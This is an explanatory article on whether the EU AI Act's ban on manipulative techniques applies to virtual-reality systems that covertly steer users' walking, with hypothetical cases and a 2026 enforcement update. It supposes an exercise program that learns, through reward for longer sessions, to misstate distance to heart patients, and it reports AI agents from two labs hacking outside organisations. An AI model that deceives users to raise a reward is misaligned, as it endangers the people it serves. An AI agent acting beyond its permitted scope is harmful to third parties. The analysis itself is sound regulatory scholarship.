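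**Material distortion of behaviour** requires the technique to have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". A minor influence is not enough. This condition is the hardest to apply to altered walking, because a player who crosses a virtual room to press a button has made and carried out their own decision, even if their body ended up somewhere unexpected.

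The distorted behaviour must cause someone significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. According to the Commission, bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify, but deaths, injuries with lasting consequences and the destruction of property do. Authorities should also consider how many people a system affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable.

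The harm must also follow from the technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this causal link as a fifth condition. A supplier is not responsible for harm from outside factors that it could not foresee or control.

### Two cases, and two that fall between them

A game might use a learned controller to bend players' paths away from the walls. An exercise program for people recovering from heart trouble might be rewarded for longer sessions and learn to apply a translation gain of 0.86. A patient who saw themselves walk 5 kilometres would then have walked 5.8. Patients in this program use the displayed distance to decide when to rest.

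| Condition | Game | Exercise program |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden or deceptive technique | Probably | Yes |
| Material distortion of behaviour | No, players go where they chose to go | Probably, patients decide on false information |
| Significant harm | No, players hit fewer walls | Yes, if the extra effort is reasonably likely to cause serious illness |
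| Likely result | Allowed | Banned |

The exercise program resembles one of the European Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot that encourages excessive exercise and causes a heart attack. The Commission considers that chatbot banned even if its supplier never intended the effect. The game is clearly allowed, and would be even if players never learned about the redirection.

If a program steers someone toward a real staircase and they fall, the harm is significant, but it is less clear that they made a different *decision*, because they meant to walk straight ahead and believed they were doing so. The Commission's explanation is slightly broader than the Act, because it also covers people who "behave in a way" they otherwise would not have. The Commission also says that an informed decision requires knowledge of how the system may affect one's behaviour, which the victim lacked. A court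 could accept that argument. But the Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the highest fines, so a ban that seems at first to cover steering only the body may not apply to it.

A virtual shop that steers people toward a more expensive T-shirt may well change their decision, as the added logos in Wang's experiment seem to have done, but paying a little too much for a shirt is not significant harm. The Act would probably apply to the shop only if the losses were large or added up across many people.

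Other laws could fill some of these gaps. EU consumer law bans unfair commercial practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they would not otherwise buy, and the European Commission notes that authorities need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed. This law fits the shop example better than the AI Act does. The victim in the staircase example could use product safety and liability rules, which continue to apply alongside the Act.

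Children have extra protection under Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be hidden. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. A headset game that openly encouraged a child to do the same could also fall within the ban.

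### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. According to the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series, national authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

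Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this ban. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged and, alongside it, new bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Those bans began to apply in December 2026.

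Enforcement has been slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The first test of the rules came in October and concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission was questioning both companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No case under the manipulation ban appears to be public, in virtual reality or elsewhere, so it is not known how an authority would treat a system that bends a user's walking path.

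More rules may follow. In November, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on a leaked proposal, still in draft, to outlaw ten manipulative designs.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the authorities, but people who have been steered without noticing have no such grounds. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, but to prove a case they would need records of what the headset displayed and what the program was rewarded for. Enforcement of the Act's ban on covert steering will therefore depend heavily on whether headsets keep those records.
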